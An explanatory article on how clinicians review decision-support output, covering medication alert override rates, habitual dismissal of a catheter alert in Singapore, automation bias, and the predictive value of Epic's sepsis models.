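# Which AI outputs clinicians skim or click through, and how workflow design changes what they review

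## The forms AI output takes in clinical work, and how review is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists information or advice about the patient they are treating. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, where a hospital keeps its notes, test results and orders. The older kind gives warnings based on fixed rules that people wrote, such as a message that two drugs interact badly. Hospitals have since added models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, and language models that write notes and letters.

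Almost all of this output goes to a clinician, who is supposed to check it before it affects care. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as AI reviewer and "the final filter", and warns that people do not always review consistently. Clinicians read some of the output closely and some hardly at all. Finding out which requires knowing where the output appears in the working day and what a hospital can observe about the clinician viewing it.

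### Rules, predictions and drafts

A rule-based alert appears when a predefined condition is met. For example, a warning opens if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability*, a legal summary of US certification requirements, traces such rules to expert consensus. Developers instead fit a predictive model to data from past patients, and the model uses a new patient's data to produce an estimate. *Decision support interventions*, from ONC, the US federal office that issued those requirements, defines the predictive category as technology built on models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

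That definition is broad. An earlier slide deck on the proposed rule, ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), gives as examples a regression calculator for heart disease, neural networks that predict sepsis, and large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. A reviewer checking a sepsis score has one number to act on or not, while a drafted note may run to forty sentences, any of which could be wrong. The note may also omit something it should include, and an omission leaves no visible gap.

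The ONC slides list alerts, order sets and flowsheets as ways to deliver predictive output, and rule-based advice uses the same functions. In record systems made by Epic, a large US vendor, the output usually arrives as a "best practice advisory", and a nurse who sees one may be unable to tell whether a fixed rule or a neural network triggered it. Much of what researchers know about ignored alerts comes from rule-based medication warnings that predate current AI. Those findings apply to predictive alerts to the extent that clinicians are reacting to the window, the interruption and the repetition, but they apply less well where clinicians are reacting to how often the content is right.

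We consider only alerts here, not alarms from bedside monitors. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) defines an alert as a signal that software generates from a rule, an order, a documentation event or a model, and an alarm as one that a device generates from a measured bodily state or a technical fault.

### One patient's day

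This section follows an invented patient, a woman of seventy who came in overnight with pneumonia. Few hospitals would run all the software used in her care, but each piece has a real counterpart. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed prediction models that hospitals and emergency departments had put into use, and classified the ways their output reached staff. The first five forms of output described here follow that classification.

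An interruptive alert covers the screen until the clinician responds. For example, when a nurse enters a low blood pressure, a sepsis model recalculates the patient's risk and triggers an alert if the risk crosses a threshold. Interruptive alerts are the most common form of AI output in real deployments, according to Amusa and colleagues, but their frequency varies widely. At the University of California, San Diego, a deep-learning sepsis model called COMPOSER alerted each nurse about 1.65 times a month. At two Duke University facilities, advisories based on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, fired more than 100 times in 24 hours for some patients.

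The pop-up window may also let clinicians start orders or call colleagues. In one sepsis advisory in the review, ticking a box opened the sepsis order set, a bundle of orders that clinicians commonly place together. Another advisory let the nurse page a resident, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside. Amusa and colleagues count the linked order set and the team notification as separate forms, though both can start from the same pop-up.

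The patient's risk score also appears on a flowsheet, the grid where staff record observations, but nobody is required to look at it there. Passive displays like this can go unnoticed. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019), seven of the 12 clinicians who tried a non-interruptive alert did not quickly notice it and had to be shown where it was on the screen. Duke's Sepsis Watch program addressed this problem by making rapid response nurses responsible for monitoring its dashboard of high-risk patients.

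A pharmacist opens a worklist in which a tool called PARADE ranks patients in real time by their risk of an adverse drug event. Our patient's position determines how soon the pharmacist gets to her chart. In the radiology department, her chest X-ray appears with an outline around a shadow in one lung. A mark on an image falls outside the five patterns, and US law also treats it differently. Software that analyses a medical image is a medical device under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. The FDA is more lenient with software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It does not intend to enforce the legal requirements against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, including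 that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

AI programs can listen to the conversation on a ward round and draft the progress note. Language models can also draft replies to questions that patients send through the hospital's messaging portal. A clinician is expected to check each draft before signing the note or sending the reply.

These forms differ in how much they ask of the clinician, and so in the traces that a record system can keep.

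| Form | What the clinician has to do | What the system can log |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | Respond before the screen is free again | The response, and the seconds it took |
| Passive display | Nothing | Whether anyone opened it, if opening takes a click |
| Worklist | Pick a patient | Charts opened, tasks completed |
| Linked order set | Tick a box, then sign the orders | Orders signed, changed or removed |
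| Team notification | Answer the page or task | Time to acknowledgement |
| Draft | Check, correct, then sign or send | The difference between the draft and the final text |
| Mark on an image | Agree or disagree with it in the report | The final report, set against the mark |

### What the measures of review count

The override rate is the most widely available figure. An override means closing an alert, or continuing past it, without doing what it recommends, whether or not that was the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, the traditional decision-support warnings about allergies, interactions and doses, and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Reviewers in those studies also checked the charts and judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides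 appropriate, so a high override rate does not prove that clinicians aren't reading the alerts, though it is often taken as proof.

Two of the studies show that when override rates are high, the overrides can be mostly appropriate or mostly inappropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues found that primary care prescribers accepted 40% of drug-interaction alerts and overrode the rest. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode the most, and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs and kidney function. Only 29.4% of the 289 overrides they sampled were appropriate.

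Clinicians can be right to override an alert for mundane reasons. One clinician at a Boston hospital told Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, that staff long ago recorded itching caused by opioids as an allergy, so every new opioid order brings up an allergy warning that the clinician must explain away again. There may be many such alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure is not an estimate for alerts in general.

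An override rate alone doesn't establish that clinicians were inattentive or that patients were harmed. A clinician may have read the alert and disagreed with it. Even when an override is judged "inappropriate", the patient may not have been harmed, and only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues collected evaluated adverse drug events. People in the same hospital can also interpret the same rate differently. An information-systems employee told Khan and Schnipper that a best practice advisory (BPA) accepted even 20% of the time is "a really good BPA", while the clinicians they interviewed cared whether an alert was accurate and gave them new information.

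Dwell time is the number of seconds between an output appearing and the clinician's response. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, a study of alerts about urinary catheters, treated dismissal in under one second as a sign that the physician had probably not assessed the content. Longer times are harder to interpret. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors said they recognised familiar alerts from a title, a colour or a layout, and often felt they had understood them. A two-second dismissal may therefore be efficient recognition. If the response takes thirty seconds, the clinician may have been thinking carefully, confused, or on the phone.

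Passive alerts don't require a response that researchers can time, so researchers look at what the clinician did next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 non-interruptive alerts that primary care physicians had opened. Physicians went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of them; the others stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds. These data are also ambiguous, because most of the alerts only passed on information and may not have required further action.

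The natural measure of review for drafts is the share of words edited, which is the number of words the clinician added, removed or replaced before signing, divided by the length of the draft. Edit rates matter a good deal in the debate over AI-written notes, but they don't show whether the clinician read the draft. A perfect draft that a doctor read line by line and left alone scores zero, and so does a faulty draft that the doctor signed without reading. Edit rates also give every word equal weight. Removing the "no" from "no chest pain" is a one-word edit that reverses the finding, while a doctor can rewrite half a note for style and leave a wrong dose in place.

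Investigators can avoid this problem by planting known errors in the output and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is the most direct test of checking because the investigators know the right answers beforehand. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

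That is a large effect, and comparing each reader with themselves is a strong design. But the tool was simulated and the readers knew they were in an experiment, which could push the result either way. Readers will look harder than usual if they suspect a trap, but may look less hard if they know that no patient is waiting for the result.

Finally, eye-tracking equipment can record where on the screen a reviewer's eyes rest and for how long. Of these measures, gaze comes closest to attention itself. It can show that a reviewer never looked at an explanation panel, for example, but it is much weaker evidence that they took something in. A junior doctor in Newton's study said of notices about expiring medication orders that "my eyes will gloss over it". An eye tracker might well have logged those notices as seen.

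None of these measures picks up the absence of an alert. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating AI decision support, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance. If our patient deteriorates in the afternoon and the sepsis model's score stays below its threshold, no alert opens and nobody clicks, so the log is empty just when someone may have stopped checking.

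### Why clinicians ignore some output and accept other output

Alert fatigue is reduced attention to alerts after exposure to many of them, especially irrelevant ones. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites, and none described it as all or nothing. It occurred during busy ward rounds, late at night, or with particular types of alert. Sometimes the doctors did not notice an alert, sometimes they recognised it but processed it only superficially, and sometimes working out what it meant took so much effort that they eventually stopped trying. They objected to repeated alerts, irrelevant alerts, and several alerts at once, but rarely to volume alone.

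Habitual dismissal is closing a familiar alert automatically, without assessing its content. It overlaps with fatigue, but many clinicians who worked this way did not think of themselves as fatigued. One doctor described the mental process as "it's an ECG one, cancel". Both fatigue and habit develop when clinicians repeatedly open messages, find nothing worth acting on, and learn that reading them is wasted effort. A clinician in the Boston interviews could not recall ever having caught a new case of sepsis because of the sepsis alert. After enough such experiences, clinicians stop reading the messages and do not use the output even when it is correct.

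Automation bias develops from the opposite experience, with a system that is usually right. It is the tendency to accept a system's output, or miss what the system missed, because one relies on it instead of checking. AHRQ notes that the bias is worse under time pressure and heavy workload, and that people monitor automated systems less well when those systems are highly reliable. A doctor who has signed two hundred good drafts has good reason to expect the next to be good too, and can come to see checking as wasted effort and sign a draft that is wrong.

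In both cases, clinicians save effort by defaulting to the response that has usually been safe. They close an alert if most alerts are wrong, and sign a draft if most drafts are right. A busy clinician may give each the same two-second glance. A more accurate system could therefore replace one problem with the other. Newton and colleagues suggest that clinicians might accept AI-based alerts with a high positive predictive value (the share of alerts that concern a patient who has, or will develop, the condition) as automatically as they dismiss older alerts. This is conjecture for now, since as far as the researchers know, their participants had used only rule-based alerts. Even so, if a hospital installs a better model and its override rate falls, that rate alone won't show whether staff have started to read the alerts or are accepting them without reading them.

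## Why clinicians close repeated pop-up alerts without reading them

The most detailed record of clinicians dismissing a single alert comes from Jurong Health Campus in Singapore, which runs a 700-bed general hospital and a 400-bed community hospital. In March 2017, the campus added a pop-up to its Epic record system to prompt physicians to check whether patients still needed their urinary catheters, which can cause infections when left in for days. The alert followed a fixed rule and involved no AI.

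### The catheter alert

The alert appeared whenever a physician opened the chart of a patient who had had a catheter for an extended period. The physician could stop the alert by ordering the catheter's removal or giving a reason for keeping it. If the physician clicked the dismiss button instead, the alert came back the next time a physician opened the chart.

In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang and colleagues analysed the system's logs up to December 2018. Over that period, 1,874 patients triggered 66,049 alerts, about 35 each. The 1,152 physicians who responded dismissed 91.2% of the alerts. They closed 13.2% of all alerts in under one second, 57% in under two seconds and 72.5% in under three. Nearly half (45.6%) of the alerts appeared during ward rounds.

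Physicians also got faster, averaging 5.90 seconds on their first catheter alert and 2.43 seconds on their sixtieth. Dismissal times looked similar at every rank from intern to specialist. Some of the drop may reflect a change in who was responding, because the average physician received about 57 of these alerts over the whole period, and the figure for the sixtieth comes only from those who received more than that.

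### The habit formula

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether physicians were dismissing the alert out of habit. They gave each physician a habit score, H, between 0 and 1, and updated it after every alert:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α(a(t) − H(t))

H(t) is the physician's score when alert number t appears, and a(t) is 1 if the physician dismisses that alert and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, α, sets how far each response moves the score. Every physician's score started at 0, because the hospital had built the alert itself and nobody had seen it before.

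If α = 0.05 and a physician dismisses every alert, the first dismissal raises H from 0 to 0.05. The second adds 5% of the remaining distance to 1, raising H to 0.0975. After n consecutive dismissals, H is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.51 after 14 alerts and 0.95 after 60.

If the physician acknowledges the next alert and gives a reason for keeping the catheter, a(t) is 0, so H loses 5% of its value and falls from 0.95 to 0.91. Fourteen more dismissals return it to 0.95. One considered response therefore barely changes the score of a physician with a long run of dismissals, though physicians' minds may not work the way the formula does. The speed of learning, α, is also an assumption. The first 14 dismissals give a score of 0.13 with α = 0.01 and 0.77 with α = 0.1.

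The researchers ran the analysis with all three values and compared each physician's responses over time. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, and the odds of dismissing it within one second were 36% to 51% higher.

### Habit or "not my task"?

H is a running average of the physician's past dismissals, weighted toward recent ones. The main result is therefore that physicians who have recently dismissed the alert tend to dismiss it again. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced H with the plain past dismissal rate. Habit would produce this pattern, but so would any reason for dismissing the alert that lasts from one day to the next.

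The most obvious explanation for a clinician repeatedly closing a catheter alert may be that another team is responsible for the catheter. For example, a cardiologist might open the chart to check a potassium result. Closing the alert is reasonable each time it appears, but the cardiologist's habit score still rises towards 1.

The alert's design also inflates the dismissal rate, because dismissing an alert leads to another one, while answering it stops them. The 91.2% dismissal rate is therefore a poor guide to how many catheters went unreviewed. Physicians acted on 5,813 of the 66,049 alerts, or about three per patient. If a patient's chart produces 35 alerts and physicians answer three, the dismissal rate is 91%, even though they have recorded a decision about the catheter three times. We can't tell from these totals how evenly the answers were spread across patients, and some patients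 may have had none.

There is some direct evidence that timing and roles matter. One junior doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed explained dismissing an alert about resuscitation status by saying "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The Singapore hospital later removed what appears to be the same catheter alert. In *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records*, Ng, Kansal and colleagues attribute that alert's high override rate partly to its opening at the wrong point in the workflow and partly to its window containing too much information.

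The person who sees an alert may also not be the one who made the prescribing decision. In *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) shadowed 14 specialty teams and found that senior doctors strongly influenced prescribing decisions but rarely used the ordering system, where the alerts appeared. Some clinicians may also assume that a colleague will deal with the problem. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that the available reasons for overriding an alert included some for leaving the problem to another party, who often could not see the reason selected.

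This could explain most of the headline dismissal rate in the Singapore result. It could also explain some of the speed of the dismissals, since a doctor who recognises the window and knows that another team is responsible for the catheter needs only a moment to close the alert.

It is less clear that responsibility for catheters explains the link between H and the next dismissal. The analysis compared physicians with themselves, so a doctor who was never responsible for catheters could not have produced that link. But responsibility also changes between patients and shifts. The same doctor may manage the catheters on one ward by day and cover unfamiliar patients at night, and would dismiss a run of alerts during each covering shift. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the ward, the specialty in charge and the number of earlier alerts, but these are at best rough proxies for who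 was responsible for the catheter.

The timing data give only weak support to the habit explanation. When physicians were compared with themselves, going from no habit to full habit was associated with a response about 1.2 seconds faster, but at P < .10 the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even if physicians who closed the window in under a second hadn't read it, these logs can't show whether they had stopped thinking about the catheter or had correctly decided that it wasn't their responsibility. Wang and colleagues claim only an association, and say that showing habit was the cause would require studying physicians' intentions. A simpler check would be to compare the doctor responsible for the catheter with everyone else who opened the same chart. If the responsible doctors dismissed the alert just as often and as fast, lack of responsibility would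 be a poor explanation for the dismissals.

### How often clinicians override medication alerts

Research on medication alerts goes back further, and almost all of it concerns rule-based software. Papers repeatedly report that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* traces this range to a 2006 systematic review, while *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* credits it to "a landmark study" by Phansalkar and colleagues. The range combines results from different alerts, hospitals and software, so the original counts are more informative.

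*Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003) covered five practices in Boston. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) followed 2,872 clinicians in three US states who used a common prescribing system. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, by Topaz, Seger and colleagues, used ten years of allergy alerts from two Boston hospitals. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* gives counts from a study by Bryant and colleagues at two university hospitals. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reported on inpatients at a single hospital.

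| Source | Alerts | Allergy alerts overridden | Interaction alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* | 3,481 | 91.2% | 89.4% (high severity only) |
| *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* | 233,537 | 77.0% | 90.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 611,192 | 86.3% | not studied |
| Bryant and colleagues, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* | 2,455 | 90.9% | 95.1% |
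| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | 24,849 | not studied | 60% |
| *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 7,098 | not studied | 92% |

The low figure of 60% comes from practices that had screened their interaction alerts to minimise unimportant warnings, which may be why clinicians there accepted more of them. At the Boston hospitals, the share of allergy alerts that clinicians overrode rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

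### Whether the overrides were appropriate

Reviewers who check the charts usually find that clinicians were right to override allergy alerts. In the studies Poly and colleagues tabulated that rated allergy overrides separately, reviewers judged at least 83% of these overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from none to more than 80%. This range probably reflects differences in the drugs and the reviewers' criteria as much as differences in how careful the prescribers were.

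Some of these numbers mean something different in the review than in the original study. Poly and colleagues list 63.5% of the overrides in the 2003 Boston study as appropriate. According to the abstract of *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care*, reviewers judged 36.5% of the *alerts* inappropriate, in a sample that included alerts physicians had obeyed. The review seems to have subtracted 36.5 from 100 and reported the result as the share of overrides that were appropriate, even though an inappropriate alert is a good reason to override.

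In a large inpatient study at a teaching hospital, the share of alert overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Medicare Web's *Almost half of EHR medication alerts overrides are inappropriate* (2017) reports that clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but the figure was only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. Healthcare Dive adds that most overrides of age-based substitutions were also inappropriate, while most overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate. A hospital that looked only at the overall override rate would miss the problem with the kidney alerts.

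Inappropriate overrides can expose patients to serious risks. Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* identified 158 of them. Of these, 28.5% raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 16.5% the risk of damage to the heart. Showing that overrides harmed patients is much harder. In the 189 charts sampled for the 2003 study, reviewers found three adverse drug events after overrides and none after obeyed alerts, too few to establish a difference.

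### Irrelevance and repetition

Researchers usually attribute high override rates to irrelevant alerts, repeated alerts, heavy workloads or habit. Clinicians do seem to consider relevance somewhat. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that they accepted between 2.2% and 43.1% of high-severity interaction alerts, depending on the classes of drugs involved. That range would be hard to explain if they closed every alert without noticing which drugs it named. Topaz and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 74.6% of allergy alerts when the prescribed drug exactly matched the recorded allergy, and 89.1% when it only belonged to the same group.

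Clinicians distinguish only to a limited extent between serious and minor alerts, though. They accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts and 7.1% of low-severity ones, a small difference for labels meant to separate dangerous combinations from trivial ones. The Boston clinicians also overrode 74.1% of exact-match allergy alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Many of those overrides may have been sound. At the one hospital where reasons were available, about half of all stated reasons were that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

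Once a patient has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble, the doctor learns very little from a warning at every renewal. In *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care*, the odds of an override were almost 18 times higher for a renewal than for a new prescription. Topaz and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 77.4% of first-time allergy alerts and 89.7% of repeats.

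In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed nearly 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician had already received about a quarter of the reminders, and nearly a third of the drug alerts, for the same patient that year. Clinicians accepted 10% fewer reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats, and 30% fewer for each additional reminder per visit.

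These are comparisons between clinicians' averages, so they don't prove that adding one reminder to a visit causes the drop. Clinicians who get more reminders may also have more complicated patients, though the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how many conditions the patients had.

Past responses strongly predicted later ones here as well. If clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, the chance of overriding a repeat was 99.9%, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted it. For reminders, the figures were 87.9% and 51.9%. As in the Singapore study, it was unclear whether clinicians were acting out of habit or had a good reason the first time that still applied.

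Some repeated alerts may become informative again if enough time passes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians were more likely to override an alert with each additional one, but more likely to accept it after a longer gap between prescriptions, with a turning point at 409 days. Clinicians may remember last month's decision and see no reason to reopen it, but be willing to look again after a year.

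### Workload and habit

Ancker and colleagues found no link between how often clinicians accepted alerts and how many patients or visits they had in a year. This counts against the idea that a large caseload is enough to produce alert fatigue, but I would not read more into it than that. Annual totals don't measure how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Being busy at that moment may still matter. Clinicians often say they skip alerts because they are busy, and the junior doctors in Newton's interviews singled out busy ward rounds and late nights.

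*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposes that prescribers override alerts out of habit, triggered by cues in their surroundings. The idea came from ward rounds the same research group had shadowed, where about half of all medication orders triggered an alert and prescribers rarely read the text.

In a later experiment, *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues recruited 127 university students with no experience of prescribing software and told them that they were testing its usability. Each student entered 60 medication orders, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them. Everyone then entered the same 20 orders with the same ten alerts. Students in the 10% group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert in this second phase, compared with 10.8 seconds in the 50% group and 10.2 seconds in the 80% group.

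Because the researchers set the number of alerts themselves, this is better evidence than any hospital log that exposure shortens dwell time. But students responded correctly to between 86% and 91% of alerts regardless of earlier exposure, and dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct. Shorter dwell times can evidently result from practice as well as inattention, which is another reason for caution about the falling times in Singapore.

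The relevance of a student's earlier alerts did not affect dwell time either. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students never found out whether their responses were correct, and so could not learn how reliable the alerts were. They point out that hospital doctors rarely get this feedback either. Students also lack the clinical knowledge to spot an irrelevant warning quickly, so the result may not apply to experienced prescribers.

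If repeated exposure dulls people's responses, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues tested this on six newly launched reminders. Only one showed an early peak followed by a decline, a flu vaccination reminder that naturally becomes less useful as patients get vaccinated elsewhere. But in another study they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an 18-month study of a whole hospital, overrides rose most among the doctors who received the most alerts.

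The results may conflict because the alerts appeared at different rates. The Singapore alert opened with every visit to the chart, while many of the New York reminders were due once a quarter or once a year. The New York clinicians also received more than 4,000 reminders in a typical year. They may already have been in the habit of closing the reminder window before a new reminder appeared in it, so there would be no early peak. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two studies, and that possibility makes the New York result weaker evidence against habit than it looks.

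I think repetition is the best supported of the four explanations, largely because repeated alerts are often also irrelevant. Habit probably adds to the effect, but no study here clearly separates habit from a sensible decision that the clinician makes once and sticks to.

We know far less about whether the same causes apply to AI alerts. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey, found that nurses with more alert fatigue reported a stronger intention to override AI-based advice. It measured intentions at a single point in time, so it can't show that fatigue causes overrides or that these nurses override more alerts in practice.

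## Risk scores: false alarms, recipients and timing

A hospital can estimate how many of a risk model's alerts will be false before switching it on. The estimate is often high because most patients do not have the condition. Whether clinicians still respond to the alerts depends partly on who receives them, when they arrive and what the recipient is expected to do.

### How often a sepsis alert is right

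The calculation needs three numbers. Prevalence is the share of patients who have or will develop sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of those patients who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not. Together they give the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

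Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity was 83%. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, it missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. If those were 67% of the cases, there were about 2,550 cases, or 6.6% of hospitalizations.

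The model therefore alerted correctly for about 840 patients. It also alerted for about 6,100 of the roughly 35,900 patients without sepsis, or 17%. Of the roughly 6,940 alerts, 12% were correct, which is the figure Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives. The alerts covered 18% of all hospitalizations, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports.

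A clinician must evaluate about eight patients here to find one true case, calculated by dividing 1 by the PPV. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Medicine the same figure. Healthcare Innovation reports 15 for what sounds like the same rule, a single alert per patient. Eight fits the other results better, because a clinician who picked patients at random would also find one case in 15 at this prevalence. If clinicians instead re-evaluated a patient every time the score exceeded the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would evaluate 109 patients per case.

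An alert from this model nearly doubles the odds that the patient has sepsis, since the 33% sensitivity divided by the 17% false-alarm rate is 1.9. That matters if sepsis was already a serious possibility, but on a ward where it is rare, the patient probably still doesn't have it. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 4% where 2% of patients have sepsis and 33% where 20% do.

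Reducing false alarms would raise the PPV more than catching more cases. Catching twice as many of the Michigan cases at the same false-alarm rate would have raised the PPV from 12% to 22%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 17% to 5% without catching more cases would have raised it to 32%.

### The model in use now

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 125 health care organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were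 using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1. If the switch continued at that pace, version 2 is probably more common now, but a hospital that says it uses "the Epic sepsis model" could mean either.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

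| Health system | Prevalence | Specificity | PPV | Patients evaluated per true case | Alerts per case developing within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 8 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 4 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 4 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 5 | 21 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. At the same sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of only 7% to 14%. But the differences between hospitals are large, and prevalence does not explain them. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet its PPV was higher than Michigan's because its false-alarm rate was much lower. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising infections that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. An earlier research letter had similar results for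 Epic's model, which performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Hospitals cannot safely use each other's alert thresholds. Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory had to alert at 37 to catch the same share.

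A better model doesn't necessarily bring clinicians fewer false alarms per true case. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. At one threshold it caught 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for version 1 in the 2021 test. A hospital that chose this threshold would find more patients with sepsis, but because the PPV was only 11.4%, its nurses would still get about eight false alarms per true case.

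### Alerts that follow the clinician's own suspicion

Even a correct alert can be useless. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient with low blood pressure, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so the order itself could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert. The alert would count as a true positive, but the doctor would learn nothing from it.

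University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this problem in 77,000 hospitalized adults. Mirugwe's *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model scored 87% overall, but 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These appear to be AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so 50% is no better than chance.

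The 2021 test allows a rough count of alerts that could have changed care. Healthcare IT News reports that the model identified 7% of patients with sepsis whom a clinician had missed. The wording is ambiguous, but even if it means 7% of all patients with sepsis, that is about 180 people. The model alerted for about 6,940 patients, which on that reading is 39 for each one whom clinicians had missed. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed. Epic replied that the model's purpose is to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that each hospital must choose thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

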